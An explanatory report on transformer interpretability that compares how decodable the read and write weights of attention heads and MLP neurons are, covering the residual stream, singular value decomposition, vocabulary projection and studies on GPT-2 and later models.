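# What transformer components read from and write to the residual stream, and which side carries more decodable meaning

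## How transformer components read from and write to the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and revises these lists layer by layer until the last token's list yields a prediction of the next token. Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) make the revisions. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, while MLPs transform the information at a single position. Both have separate weights for reading input and writing output, and researchers can examine either set to learn what a component does.

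Recognisable concepts, such as a country or a verb tense, may appear in the input weights, the output weights, both or neither, and it isn't obvious which set is the better place to look. The choice matters to anyone who wants to attach a monitor that flags a concept or to remove a fact from a model. The answer also depends a good deal on how one translates the weights into words, so the mechanism needs to be described carefully.

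### The stream as a running sum

Every token position has one vector that all the layers share. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers affect one another only through it. At the start, the vector is simply the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a matrix with one entry per token in its vocabulary. The first attention layer computes a new vector and adds it. The first MLP computes another and adds that, and so on up the stack. After ℓ layers the stream at one position is

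stream = embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + … + attentionℓ + MLPℓ

where each term is the vector that one layer added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, reach the same expression by unrolling the layer-by-layer update. No layer overwrites anything. A component can remove information only by adding its negative.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per token, and the model predicts from those scores. Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, each token's score is also a sum, with one contribution from each head, each MLP and the original embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this decomposition in full. So whatever a component writes to the stream contributes directly to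 the token scores, even if many layers lie in between. What a component reads has no such direct connection to the vocabulary, which is much of why the two sides are hard to compare.

The residual stream has many dimensions, but far more neurons read from and write to it. It has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, and can have tens of thousands in large models. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the neurons so far outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. The stream's individual coordinates also have no meaning of their own, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically. It therefore makes sense to interpret directions in the stream rather than individual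 coordinates.

The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* accepts that the updates are additive but disputes the stronger claim that the stream is linear in any useful sense. If someone adds a vector v at layer 5, the stream at layer 20 does not simply shift by v, because every layer in between receives a changed input and responds non-linearly. On this view, methods that treat the stream as linear must be justified by their results, not by the architecture. That seems right, and it applies to several methods in later sections.

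The second limit is that a method built for one running sum needs adapting before it can be applied to some newer designs. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with "hyper-connections", which replace the single residual stream with four parallel ones. Each layer still reads and writes, but it reads a learned mixture of the four streams and distributes its output back across them.

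### Which weights read and which write

A component reads from the residual stream by taking the dot product of the stream vector x with a direction r. The result, r · x, is large when x points along r and zero when the two are perpendicular. A component writes by adding a multiple of a direction w to the stream. Under these definitions, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) counts the embedding as a writer and the unembedding as the final reader.

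An attention head has four matrices: Q (query), K (key), V (value) and O (output). Q, K and V each turn a stream vector into a much shorter one, often 64 or 128 numbers long, and O turns a short vector back into one of the stream's length.

1. It computes a query Q x at the current position and a key K x at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of query and key, after scaling and a softmax, gives each of those positions a share of the head's attention.
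2. It computes a value V x at each position and averages the values according to those shares.
3. It multiplies the average by O and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

Q, K and V are therefore read weights, and O holds the write weights. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices act only in two pairs. The attention score between a current position i and an earlier position j is xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ, up to scaling, and the vector that moves from j to i is (OV) xⱼ times the attention share. The product QᵀK, called the QK matrix, determines where the head attends. The product OV, called the OV matrix, determines what the head copies from there and what it adds. One reason to work with the products is that a single row of V has no fixed meaning. Rotating the short vectors inside a head changes V and O individually but leaves the head's behaviour exactly the same.

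Both sides of the QK matrix read from the residual stream, while the OV matrix reads through V and writes through O. This report splits the OV matrix the same way as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, instead describe the QK matrix as the reading part of a head and the whole OV matrix as the writing part. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also compares heads within one layer and finds that they tend to read from distinct subspaces of the stream and write to slightly less distinct ones. This is a first hint that the two sides can differ, but the paper describes the effect as very weak, and overlap between subspaces doesn't show whether a person could name what is in them.

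MLPs come in an older and a newer form. In the older one, which GPT-2 uses, each neuron has one read vector r and one write vector w, and it adds

f(r · x) w

to the stream, where f is a fixed non-linear function. The MLP's output is the sum of these terms over all its neurons. Unlike the short vectors inside a head, the neurons can't be rotated away, because f acts on each one separately. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, this makes single neurons more likely to mean something on their own.

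The newer form is the gated MLP. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of open models, uses a version called SwiGLU. Here each neuron reads twice, with a gate vector g and an input vector u, and it adds

Swish(g · x) (u · x) w

where Swish(z) is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. For the whole layer, with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the formula is

MLP(x) = W_out (Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x)

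W_gate and W_in hold the read weights, and W_out holds the write weights. The gate vector largely determines whether the neuron acts, while the input vector u determines how strongly and with which sign. When u · x is negative and the gate is open, the neuron subtracts its output vector w instead of adding it. Because a gated neuron has two read vectors, any claim about its read direction has to specify which one.

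Before each read, the model also normalises the stream vector by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation, and applying a learned scaling and offset to each coordinate. Researchers "fold" every step except the division into the read weights that follow (or into the unembedding, for the last normalisation). The division only rescales the whole vector by one number per position.

### Splitting a matrix into paired directions

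The OV matrix of a GPT-2 small head has 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000, and nobody can interpret them one at a time. Singular value decomposition rewrites such a matrix M as a sum of simple terms:

M = σ₁ w₁ r₁ᵀ + σ₂ w₂ r₂ᵀ + σ₃ w₃ r₃ᵀ + …

Each term is the product of a strength σᵢ, a write direction wᵢ and a read direction rᵢ. Applying M to a stream vector x multiplies each wᵢ by σᵢ and by the dot product of x with rᵢ, then adds up the results. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the first k terms give the closest approximation to M possible with k terms. A head whose internal vectors have 64 numbers has at most 64 non-zero terms.

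The result resembles a list of neurons without the non-linear function, but it is easy to misread. The mathematics forces all the read directions to be perpendicular to one another, and all the write directions too, but a trained model's concepts need not be perpendicular. The signs are also arbitrary, since reversing both w₁ and r₁ leaves their product unchanged, so the negative end of a direction matters as much as the positive end. For a QK matrix, the paired directions are both read directions, one on the query side and one on the key side.

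Whether a matrix's left or right singular vectors read from the residual stream depends on how a paper writes its equations. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a column vector and put matrices in front of it (OV x), so the right singular vectors read and the left ones write. Ferrando and colleagues treat it as a row vector and put matrices after it (x VO), which swaps the roles. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) factors a head's OV matrix as USV and translates V into tokens to show what the head encodes, but the formula alone doesn't show whether V contains read or write directions. They are read directions if the formula follows the column convention, and write directions if the underlying code multiplies from the other side, as a lot of transformer software does. This report therefore uses only the labels "read" and "write" from here on.

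### Three tests of whether a direction means something

A direction is a list of numbers, so calling it decodable requires a way to recover something from it that people can name. Researchers use three tests for this.

The test that takes the least compute is vocabulary projection, which needs no input text and no run of the model. It multiplies the direction by the unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then sorts the tokens by score. If the top tokens are "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille", the direction seems to be about French cities. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes this operation for stream vectors, where it is the basis of the logit lens. The same multiplication works on a direction taken from the weights. One can also project through the embedding, by taking the dot product of the direction with each token's embedding vector.

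The second test is to run the model on a large body of text, record where the stream has a large dot product with a direction, and check whether those places have anything in common.

The third, causal test is to add the direction to the stream, remove it, or switch off the component it belongs to, and observe how the output changes. Barez and colleagues combine the last two tests in their example of a neuron for "blue". It should be strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activation should push the model's output towards or away from blue things.

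These tests don't work equally well for read and write directions. Activating texts suit a read direction because they show what the component responds to. They are less informative than they seem about a neuron's write direction, because the neuron's read vector determines which texts activate it. A separate test of the write vector would have to record where the residual stream itself points along that vector. Vocabulary projection has its own bias, as a very small example shows.

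### France and Paris

An example model has a three-dimensional residual stream and a single head that reads the direction r = (0, 1, 0) and writes the direction w = (1, 0, 0). The embedding of "France" is (0, 1, 0). The three unembedding vectors are (1, 0, 0) for Paris, (0.8, 0, 0.6) for Rome and (0, 0, 1) for France.

Suppose the head attends to the word "France". The stream there is (0, 1, 0), its dot product with r is 1, and the head adds (1, 0, 0) at the current position. The score for Paris rises by 1, the score for Rome rises by 0.8, and the score for France doesn't change. In effect, the head's weights store the fact that France goes with Paris, with some spillover to Rome.

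Someone who knows nothing of this and projects the two directions gets the following.

| Direction | Paris, unembedding | Rome, unembedding | France, unembedding | France, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write direction w | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Read direction r | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Decoding the head's write direction with the unembedding gives a short list of capitals, while its read direction scores zero on every token. With the embedding, the read direction decodes to "France" and the write direction decodes to nothing. Which side appears meaningful therefore depends on the matrix used to decode it, so the unembedding result alone doesn't show that the head's meaning lies on its write side.

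The other two tests would have shown that the read direction is meaningful. A search for activating texts would find mentions of France. Adding r to the stream at a position the head attends to would make the head write more of w, which would raise the score for Paris.

A difference in decodability between read and write weights can come entirely from the dictionary used to translate them, so a fair comparison uses a suitable dictionary for each. For write directions, the unembedding is the obvious candidate, because a component's output can reach it directly. For read directions, a suitable dictionary is made from what earlier components have written to the stream, which in the first layer means the embedding.

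### How far real models resemble the example

The example makes the embedding and unembedding of "France" exactly perpendicular, and real models come close to this. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports the cosine similarity between each token's embedding and its unembedding in models that keep the two matrices separate. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.012 in a version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, both open research models. Even after the researchers fitted the best linear map from one OLMo matrix to the other, the similarity reached only 0.574.

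Despite its name, the unembedding is not the inverse of the embedding. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding feeds directly into the unembedding. Such a model can at best predict which token tends to follow the current one, so it should map "Barack" to "Obama" and not back to "Barack". A read direction that matches the embedding of "Barack" could therefore easily come out as "Obama" through the unembedding, or as nothing recognisable.

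Some models, including GPT-2, "tie" the two matrices, which means they use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Tying removes the crudest form of the problem, since a read direction that matches a token's embedding also matches its unembedding, but it doesn't make the dictionary neutral. When Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied OLMo-1B with the untied version, the tied matrix resembled the untied unembedding (0.719 after a linear fit) more than the untied embedding (0.525). They traced this to early training, when the learning signal from the output end is much stronger than the signal from the input end. They didn't run the comparison on GPT-2, but if its shared matrix is also closer to an unembedding, projecting through it favors write directions.

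Elhelo and Geva apply the embedding to the read side of a head's OV matrix and the unembedding to the write side, which gives a score for every pair of input and output tokens. From these scores, they measured how often each head maps a country to its capital, counting a match when the capital is among the top 10 output tokens (top 25 for the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary). In Llama 3.1 8B, this weight-based measure correlated at 0.85 with what the heads output on prompts such as "This is a document about England". Switching off the heads that scored highest for this relation reduced Pythia 12B's accuracy at naming capitals from 97% to 0%, while switching off random heads reduced it only to 95%. The method therefore finds heads that map countries to capitals, but it tests the two sides jointly, so it can't show which is easier to decode alone.

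The embedding also stops being a good dictionary for read directions in later layers, because the stream fills with what other components have written. Wang's measurements indicate how closely later components depend on earlier ones. For a pair of neurons, the measure is the absolute cosine between the direction the earlier one writes and the direction the later one reads; for heads, it is a weighted version of this cosine. Across the models in the study, 70–89% of head pairs were aligned either far more or far less than chance. A read direction deep in the network may closely match an earlier head's output without matching any token.

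The two sides of a single head's QK matrix are both read weights, but interpreting them can require different dictionaries of vectors. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies a late head in GPT-2 small that attends back to a word when the model is already confidently predicting that word. To interpret the head's QK matrix, the paper uses unembedding vectors on the query side, because by that depth the current position holds a prediction. On the key side it uses the first MLP's output for each token, because earlier positions still carry the identity of their own words. Using embedding-like vectors on both sides gave quite different results for the match between a word and itself, even though GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

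## The singular directions of GPT-2's weight matrices

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, researchers at the AI company Conjecture, tried to translate GPT-2's read and write weights into words. For both, they used the matrix that GPT-2 shares between its embedding and unembedding. They did most of the detailed work on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP.

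They chose singular directions because single neurons had disappointed them. Other researchers had already projected individual neurons' weights onto the vocabulary and published some tidy word clusters. When Millidge and Black tried that code, they found that the published examples were cherry-picked and that most neurons mixed unrelated topics. Their own procedure has three steps:

1. Split a weight matrix into its pairs of singular directions.
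2. From each pair, keep the direction that lies in the residual stream.
3. Project that direction onto the vocabulary and judge whether the top tokens share a theme.

For an MLP matrix, step 2 involves no choice, because only the stream direction in each pair is the right length for the unembedding. In GPT-2 medium the stream has 1,024 dimensions and each MLP has 4,096 neurons. A pair from the input matrix consists of a read direction in the stream and a pattern over the neurons. A pair from the output matrix consists of a pattern over the neurons and a write direction in the stream. The two matrices are decomposed separately and have a non-linear function between them, so the fifth read direction of an MLP has no special connection to its fifth write direction.

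In the later blocks, Millidge and Black judged about 70–80% of the top 50 directions to be clearly interpretable. The OV matrices of attention heads gave the most striking word lists. In head 10 of block 22, the second direction was about writing, the third and fourth about recordings, the fifth and sixth about journals and newspapers, and the seventh about social media, especially Twitter. The list for the first direction contained only very common words, as in many heads. The directions in head 3 of the same block shared no subject, but several were clear individually. One had fire words at its positive end and ice words at its negative end. MLP matrices covered a wider mix of topics. One input matrix had a direction for politics and another for online business.

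### Input weights against output weights

The MLPs allow a direct comparison of the read and write sides because Millidge and Black applied the same test, with the same dictionary, to both the input and output weights. Looking through the lists for GPT-2 medium, they had the impression that the input weights contained more very clear directions than the output weights. That would make the read side more decodable, although the unembedding's bias would lead one to expect the opposite.

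However, they hand-labelled only the input matrices. They labelled the top 40 directions of each of the 24 matrices, 960 in all, in about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They rejected lists that clearly mixed two themes and tended to reject doubtful ones. The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily with depth. Within a matrix, the first direction was usually not interpretable, the next ones did best, and the share then declined. They did no matching hand count for the output weights, so the advantage they saw for the read side remained an impression.

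To label more directions, they automated the process with GPT-3. They first gave it a token list, framed as a question from a verbal aptitude test, and asked what most of the words had in common, allowing "no shared semantic meaning" as an answer. In a second prompt, they gave it the list and the proposed theme and asked whether the theme fitted. They counted a direction as interpretable only if GPT-3 proposed a theme and then confirmed that it fitted. They ran this on the first 30 directions of every MLP input and output matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large, 4,320 directions in total.

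The share of interpretable directions typically rose from 40–50% in the early blocks to 80–90% in the late ones, and averaged about 70–80% across blocks in all three models. Millidge and Black saw no clear difference between input and output weights across the models, though they described the data as noisy. In GPT-2 medium, however, the share for output weights peaked in the middle blocks and then fell, while the share for input weights kept rising towards the end. The other two models showed a milder decline in the final blocks. Millidge and Black couldn't explain the pattern.

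The read side did at least as well as the write side here, and if GPT-2's shared matrix is like the one in the tied OLMo-1B, it did so with a dictionary that favors writing. This counts against the simple view that meaning is on the write side, but it doesn't show that an MLP's input weights are generally easier to decode. By the late blocks, the stream at a position already contains much of the model's prediction for the next token, and an MLP that reads this prediction will have read directions that match output tokens. The input weights may have kept getting easier to decode with depth because what they read grew more similar to the dictionary.

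### Which side of an OV matrix?

For attention heads, the instruction to keep the direction that matches the stream doesn't determine which one to use. An OV matrix's input and output are both residual stream vectors, so both singular directions in each pair have the right length for the unembedding.

Millidge and Black wrote that they typically took the right singular vectors, V, but it is unclear from their notation whether V is the side that reads from the residual stream or the side that writes to it. The matrices come before the stream vector in their MLP equations, which would make V the read side, but the matrix comes after it in their formula for the final token scores, which would make V the write side. They also swapped the usual names, calling the rows of U the right singular vectors.

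Still, the lists were most likely write directions. GPT-2's standard code uses the row-vector convention, under which the right singular vectors are the ones a head writes. Millidge and Black also interpreted the lists as write directions. They reasoned that, because the OV matrix writes directly to the stream, a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other might mean that the stream represents fire and ice as opposites. When they deleted the fire direction, the model became less likely to complete a prompt with "fire". However, this deletion also removes the read direction, and its effect would look much the same in a head that reads fire and writes fire.

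If this is right, the most readable lists in the study came from one side of the OV matrix, and nobody looked at the other side. Comparing these lists with the MLP input lists doesn't isolate the difference between writing and reading, because the lists come from different components as well as different sides, so only the MLP results can be used for that comparison.

### How far to trust the labels

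People are good at finding themes in lists of words, so Millidge and Black repeated the procedure on matrices of random Gaussian numbers and found no themes. This rules out the worst case, in which the unembedding would turn any direction into a plausible cluster.

A weaker worry remains, because a theme can come from simple statistics about which words occur together. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, applies singular value decomposition to a table of how often each word occurs in each document, and its dimensions also have recognisable themes. A list of newspaper words shows that a weight matrix is aligned with a group of words that occur together, but not that the component does something specific with newspapers. Millidge and Black thought many of the early-block clusters were loose associations of this kind.

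GPT-3 tended to produce themes even for meaningless lists, and the second prompt only partly corrected this. In the hand labels, the first direction of a matrix was usually uninterpretable and later directions became less interpretable, whereas the share that GPT-3 labeled interpretable stayed roughly level across all 30 directions. Millidge and Black called this a major inconsistency. They sometimes preferred GPT-3's interpretation to their own, so neither set of labels is an obvious standard for judging the other.

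A labeller that finds themes in meaningless lists shrinks the measured difference between the two sides, even if it makes this mistake at the same rate on both. Suppose GPT-3 accepted 60% of meaningless lists and every meaningful one. If 70% of read directions and 50% of write directions had a theme, GPT-3 would label 88% and 80% as meaningful. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 8, which noise could easily hide. Running the two prompts on directions from the random matrices would have shown how often GPT-3 accepts meaningless lists, but Millidge and Black reported no such figure. The lack of a clear difference is therefore weak evidence that the two sides are equal.

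### Nearly equal strengths

Another objection concerns the directions themselves. Suppose two pairs in a matrix have exactly the same strength σ. Together they contribute

σ w₁ r₁ᵀ + σ w₂ r₂ᵀ

If w₁ and w₂ are turned by some angle within the plane they span, and r₁ and r₂ by the same angle within theirs, the sum doesn't change, so the turned pairs are an equally valid decomposition. If w₁ listed fire words and w₂ listed dog words, a turn of 45 degrees would give two directions that each mix fire with dogs. The matrix determines the plane but doesn't single out the two directions within it that a person would find meaningful.

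Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near-ties cause nearly the same problem. If two pairs have strengths 10 and 9.9, adding two terms of size 0.1 to the matrix, one linking the first pair to the second and one linking the second to the first, turns the singular directions by about 32 degrees. With strengths 10 and 5, the same change turns them by about 1 degree. How far the directions turn depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between the strengths.

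This objection seemed especially damaging at first because Millidge and Black's original plot made most of an OV matrix's 64 strengths look identical. The plot was misleading because it included the directions beyond the 64th, whose strengths are essentially zero, and the size of that drop made the differences among the first 64 hard to see. When they replotted the first 64 alone, they found a steady, roughly exponential decline, and they judged that no neighbouring strengths were close enough to cause the effect.

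That answers the objection for the strongest directions, but less well for the rest. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) lists some strengths for GPT-2 small. In one head of the last layer, they fall from 6.52 to 4.32 over 17 places, or about 2.4% per place. Rounding errors usually don't close gaps of that size, but a little further training could rotate the directions considerably. According to the documentation for *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, a TransformerLens module that repeats the procedure, numerical instability makes results inconsistent between devices.

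According to the same documentation, TransformerLens's default settings also don't reproduce the 2022 results very well. This is probably because they fold the normalisation's scaling into the read weights, whereas Millidge and Black ignored the normalisation. Folding doesn't change what the model computes, but it stretches some coordinates of the read weights more than others, which changes their singular directions. A study of read weights should therefore say whether it folded in the scaling.

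Instability doesn't obviously favor either side, because the read and write directions in a pair rotate together. Mixing would blur the token lists, so the large number of clean lists suggests that it wasn't severe in the directions Millidge and Black examined. Instability is a better reason to doubt a claim about a particular direction, such as "the seventh direction of this head is about social media", than to doubt the overall share of readable directions.

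### The QK matrices

Millidge and Black had no success interpreting the singular directions of QK matrices, which only read from the residual stream. They suspected that attention often depends more on grammar and position than on topic. Some heads, for instance, attend to whatever token came after an earlier occurrence of the current one. The directions that implement such a rule would decode to a meaningless list of tokens even if the rule is simple.

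Later work on GPT-2 small supports this explanation. Ahmad and colleagues decomposed the QK, OV, MLP input and MLP output matrices, then learned a number between 0 and 1 to scale the strength of each singular pair. They trained these numbers to keep the model's predictions close to the original while pushing as many of the numbers as possible to zero. They did this separately for three tasks. In the best-known task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". With about 9% of the pairs, the reduced model matched the full model's answer 77% of the time. On a task about choosing a later year, the reduced model kept about 5% of the pairs and matched the full model's answer only 33% of the time, though many different years are correct.

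The analysis of the QK matrices used stream vectors from real prompts to calculate how much each singular pair added to the attention score, without projecting anything onto the vocabulary. In head 6 of layer 9, which helps copy the correct name, the seventh pair added 3.5 on average for names and other entities and subtracted 4.4 for action words such as "went" and "gave". The same head's first pair responded to the first token of any prompt. In head 9 of the same layer, one pair scored the second mention of a name 2.31 points lower than the first. A token list could not have revealed what that pair does, because whether "Mary" is a first or second mention depends on the prompt.

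The QK matrices therefore contain directions that people can name, and vocabulary projection was the wrong test for them. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) reached a compatible result in the same model, finding that the features heads use to coordinate are very often combinations of only a few singular vectors. Neither result separates the two sides of a QK matrix. Each pair of singular vectors contributes the product of a query-side response and a key-side response, so Ahmad and colleagues' scores describe two read directions jointly.

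### A write direction with a name and a read direction without one

For the OV matrices, Ahmad and colleagues examined the two halves of a pair separately, with different tests. They decoded the write direction with the unembedding, and they measured the read direction's response to prompts from a pronoun task. One such prompt is "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he". The response is the dot product of the read direction with what the head gathers from the positions it attends to.

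| Singular pair in GPT-2 small | Strength | Top tokens of the write direction | Read response, "he" prompts | Read response, "she" prompts | Learned number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 9, first pair | 9.15 | her, she, She, herself, hers | −0.273 | +0.652 | 1.00 |
| Layer 9, head 7, second pair | 8.87 | His, his, He, he, himself | +0.115 | −0.453 | 1.00 |
| Layer 11, head 8, seventh pair | 6.52 | his, His, him, He, he | +0.134 | −0.412 | 1.00 |
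| Layer 11, head 7, first pair | 22.07 | herself, Her, her, hers, She | +0.755 | +0.774 | 0.00001 |

In the first three pairs, both the read and write directions concern gender. The read direction responds differently to David and to Mary, and the write direction makes the matching pronouns more or less likely. The last pair is the strongest of the four and has an equally clear token list, but its read direction responds almost identically to both kinds of prompt. It pushes equally towards feminine pronouns whoever the sentence is about, so the training switched it off.

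A researcher who looked only at token lists would have taken this last pair for the head's gender mechanism. A write direction with a clear meaning shows what a component adds, but not necessarily when. The table has no pair with a nameable read direction and a meaningless write direction, but such a pair could hardly have appeared, because Ahmad and colleagues selected these pairs for the pronoun tokens on their write side. The pronoun prompts are also very uniform, so the read direction of the last pair may well respond to something that never varies in them.

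For each gender-related pair, they then replaced the read response with its average on prompts of the other gender and added the resulting difference, along the write direction, to the residual stream after the last layer. This turned 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions into "she" on "he" prompts, but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions into "he" on "she" prompts. When they doubled the strength of the change, the figures rose to 100% and 67%. Because the change is added after every component has read from the stream, it causally tests only the write directions. The evidence for the read directions is correlational, and therefore weaker.

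### Paired directions in 2026

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, decompose the MLP matrices of the GPT-2 family into what they call detector–effector units. In their terms, the detector is a singular vector that detects a pattern in the input and controls how strongly its partner, the effector, contributes. The effector carries the meaning of the output. The method needs no training and runs orders of magnitude faster than sparse autoencoders, the separately trained networks that researchers commonly use to extract concepts from activations. To find the important units, Xue and Andrzejak measure how much each one contributes directly to the model's prediction. This scores the unit as a whole, so it doesn't rank detectors against effectors. Comparing the two is also difficult when a pair comes from a single MLP matrix, because one of its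 vectors lies in the space of neurons and can't go through the unembedding.

Work on newer models has moved towards directions that the models demonstrably use. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives reasons to expect that the singular vectors of attention heads often match concepts. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, studied Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer open model from Google with gated MLPs. They cut each matrix into tiles, typically 512 input columns wide, and decomposed each tile separately. In the MLP output matrix, a tile holds the write vectors of 512 neurons, so each pair of singular vectors describes a direction that those neurons tend to write.

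Manvi and Tajreen compared tiles with the usual decomposition of the whole matrix by measuring what share of the layer's actual output lay along each direction, beyond the share for a random direction. For the MLP output in layer 12, the average was 0.122 for tile directions and 0.015 for whole-matrix directions. They conclude that a single decomposition of the full matrix is a poor summary of what it writes. These averages exaggerate the difference, because tile directions can overlap and count the same part of the output many times. The whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so with the default 36 directions of each kind, their average share can't exceed 1/36, or 0.028. By this reckoning, the 36 whole-matrix directions together cover about half of what the layer writes, which is a fair result for the older method.

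Their steering test is more relevant to the token lists from 2022. They added a write direction to the residual stream, recorded how much each token's final score changed, and compared the ranking of these changes with the ranking predicted by applying the unembedding to that direction. A correlation of 1 would mean the token list describes the direction's effect perfectly, and 0 would mean it doesn't describe the effect at all. For MLP write directions, the correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.35 and 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and about 0.91 in the last layer. For attention write directions, it varied more in the early layers and reached about 0.75 in the last layer.

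If GPT-2 behaves similarly, the token list of an early write direction has little to do with how the direction affects the output, even when the list has a clear theme. The rise in readable directions with depth that Millidge and Black found would then partly reflect how well the unembedding suits each layer. Manvi and Tajreen ran this test only on the two matrices that write to the stream, and they did not describe any of the directions in words. For the query, key, value, gate and input matrices, they measured only how much of each matrix's own output the directions capture. A read direction would need a different test, such as adding it to the stream and checking how the component that reads it responds.

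## The input and output vectors of MLP neurons, translated into words

Singular directions describe a whole matrix, and each one can involve many neurons. A single neuron is a more natural unit for comparing reading with writing, because it pairs one read vector with one write vector. Researchers have been translating both kinds of vector into words since 2020, but have tested the two kinds differently from the start.

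### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, likened an MLP to a store of memories. They called each neuron's read vector a key, because it determines when a memory becomes active, and its write vector a value, because it determines what the memory contributes. (These keys and values are unrelated to the K and V matrices of attention.) They sampled 10 neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, which had 4,096 neurons per layer.

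To interpret a key, they ran the model on every sentence in its training data, cutting each sentence off after each successive word, and collected the 25 fragments that activated the neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the fragments. In the lower layers, the fragments often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they tended to share a subject, such as television shows.

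Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the unembedding, took the top token, and checked whether it matched the next token in the text that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random token.

This 3.5% is not comparable to the keys' perfect result, because it measures how often a write vector predicts the word that follows one particular text. A write vector whose top words are animal names would fail if the next word were "the". The calculation also assumes that every layer uses the same space as the unembedding. Geva and colleagues called this assumption naive and suggested that it might explain the failure in the lower layers.

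In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues asked annotators to name patterns in the top 30 tokens of individual write vectors. They sampled 10 vectors per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from GPT-2 small. A pattern counted if at least four tokens shared it. The top tokens of one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and those of another included "which", "whose" and "whom". In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the tokens belonged to some pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%.

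For GPT-2, that is about 11 tokens in a list of 30, compared with 5 for a random vector. Beren Millidge and Sid Black wanted roughly 70–80% of a list to fit one theme, so they would have rejected it. The difference in standards may be why they found single neurons disappointing while Geva's group found them meaningful. At least some of the lists do describe what the vectors do. When the 2022 team increased the weight of 10 write vectors, GPT-2's text became almost 50% less toxic.

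The Wikipedia model's figures, 65–80% for keys and 55% for values, can't be compared directly because the first is a share of texts and the second a share of tokens. Token lists are also harder to interpret because they lack the context that texts provide. Annotators needed 8.5 minutes on average for each list, and Geva and colleagues thought the annotators had missed many patterns. Only the 2022 study used random vectors for comparison. Texts that strongly activate even a random direction might well share something, so the finding that every key examined had a pattern is hard to interpret without that control.

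*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this division, describing earlier work as studying what concept each write vector stores and when the keys activate it. Under this description, the meaning is on the write side by definition.

### One dictionary for both vectors

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, projected the read vectors as well. Their justification starts from the dot product of a stream vector x with a key k. If E is the matrix that turns a stream vector into token scores and E′ is a matrix that undoes it, then

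x · k = (xE) · (E′k)

The first factor on the right is the stream translated into tokens. If that is meaningful, the second factor, the key translated into tokens, should be too.

An exact inverse was a poor choice for E′ because people look only at the top of a token list. Dar and colleagues took random pairs of vectors, kept only the top 1,000 tokens of each, and checked how well the shortened lists reproduced the original dot products. The similarity was 0.10 with the usual inverse and 0.83 when they multiplied the key by E instead. They therefore multiplied both keys and write vectors by E. In GPT-2, which ties its embedding and unembedding, this also amounts to finding which input tokens a key responds to.

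"Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space" mostly studies GPT-2 medium. It found that a neuron's key (input vector) and value (output vector) share more top tokens than randomly matched keys and values do. It also ran the model on 60 film reviews and compared the top tokens of the most active neurons' keys and values with those of the residual stream after that layer. Both the keys and the values overlapped more with that stream vector than with one from elsewhere, so both are related to what the model is processing.

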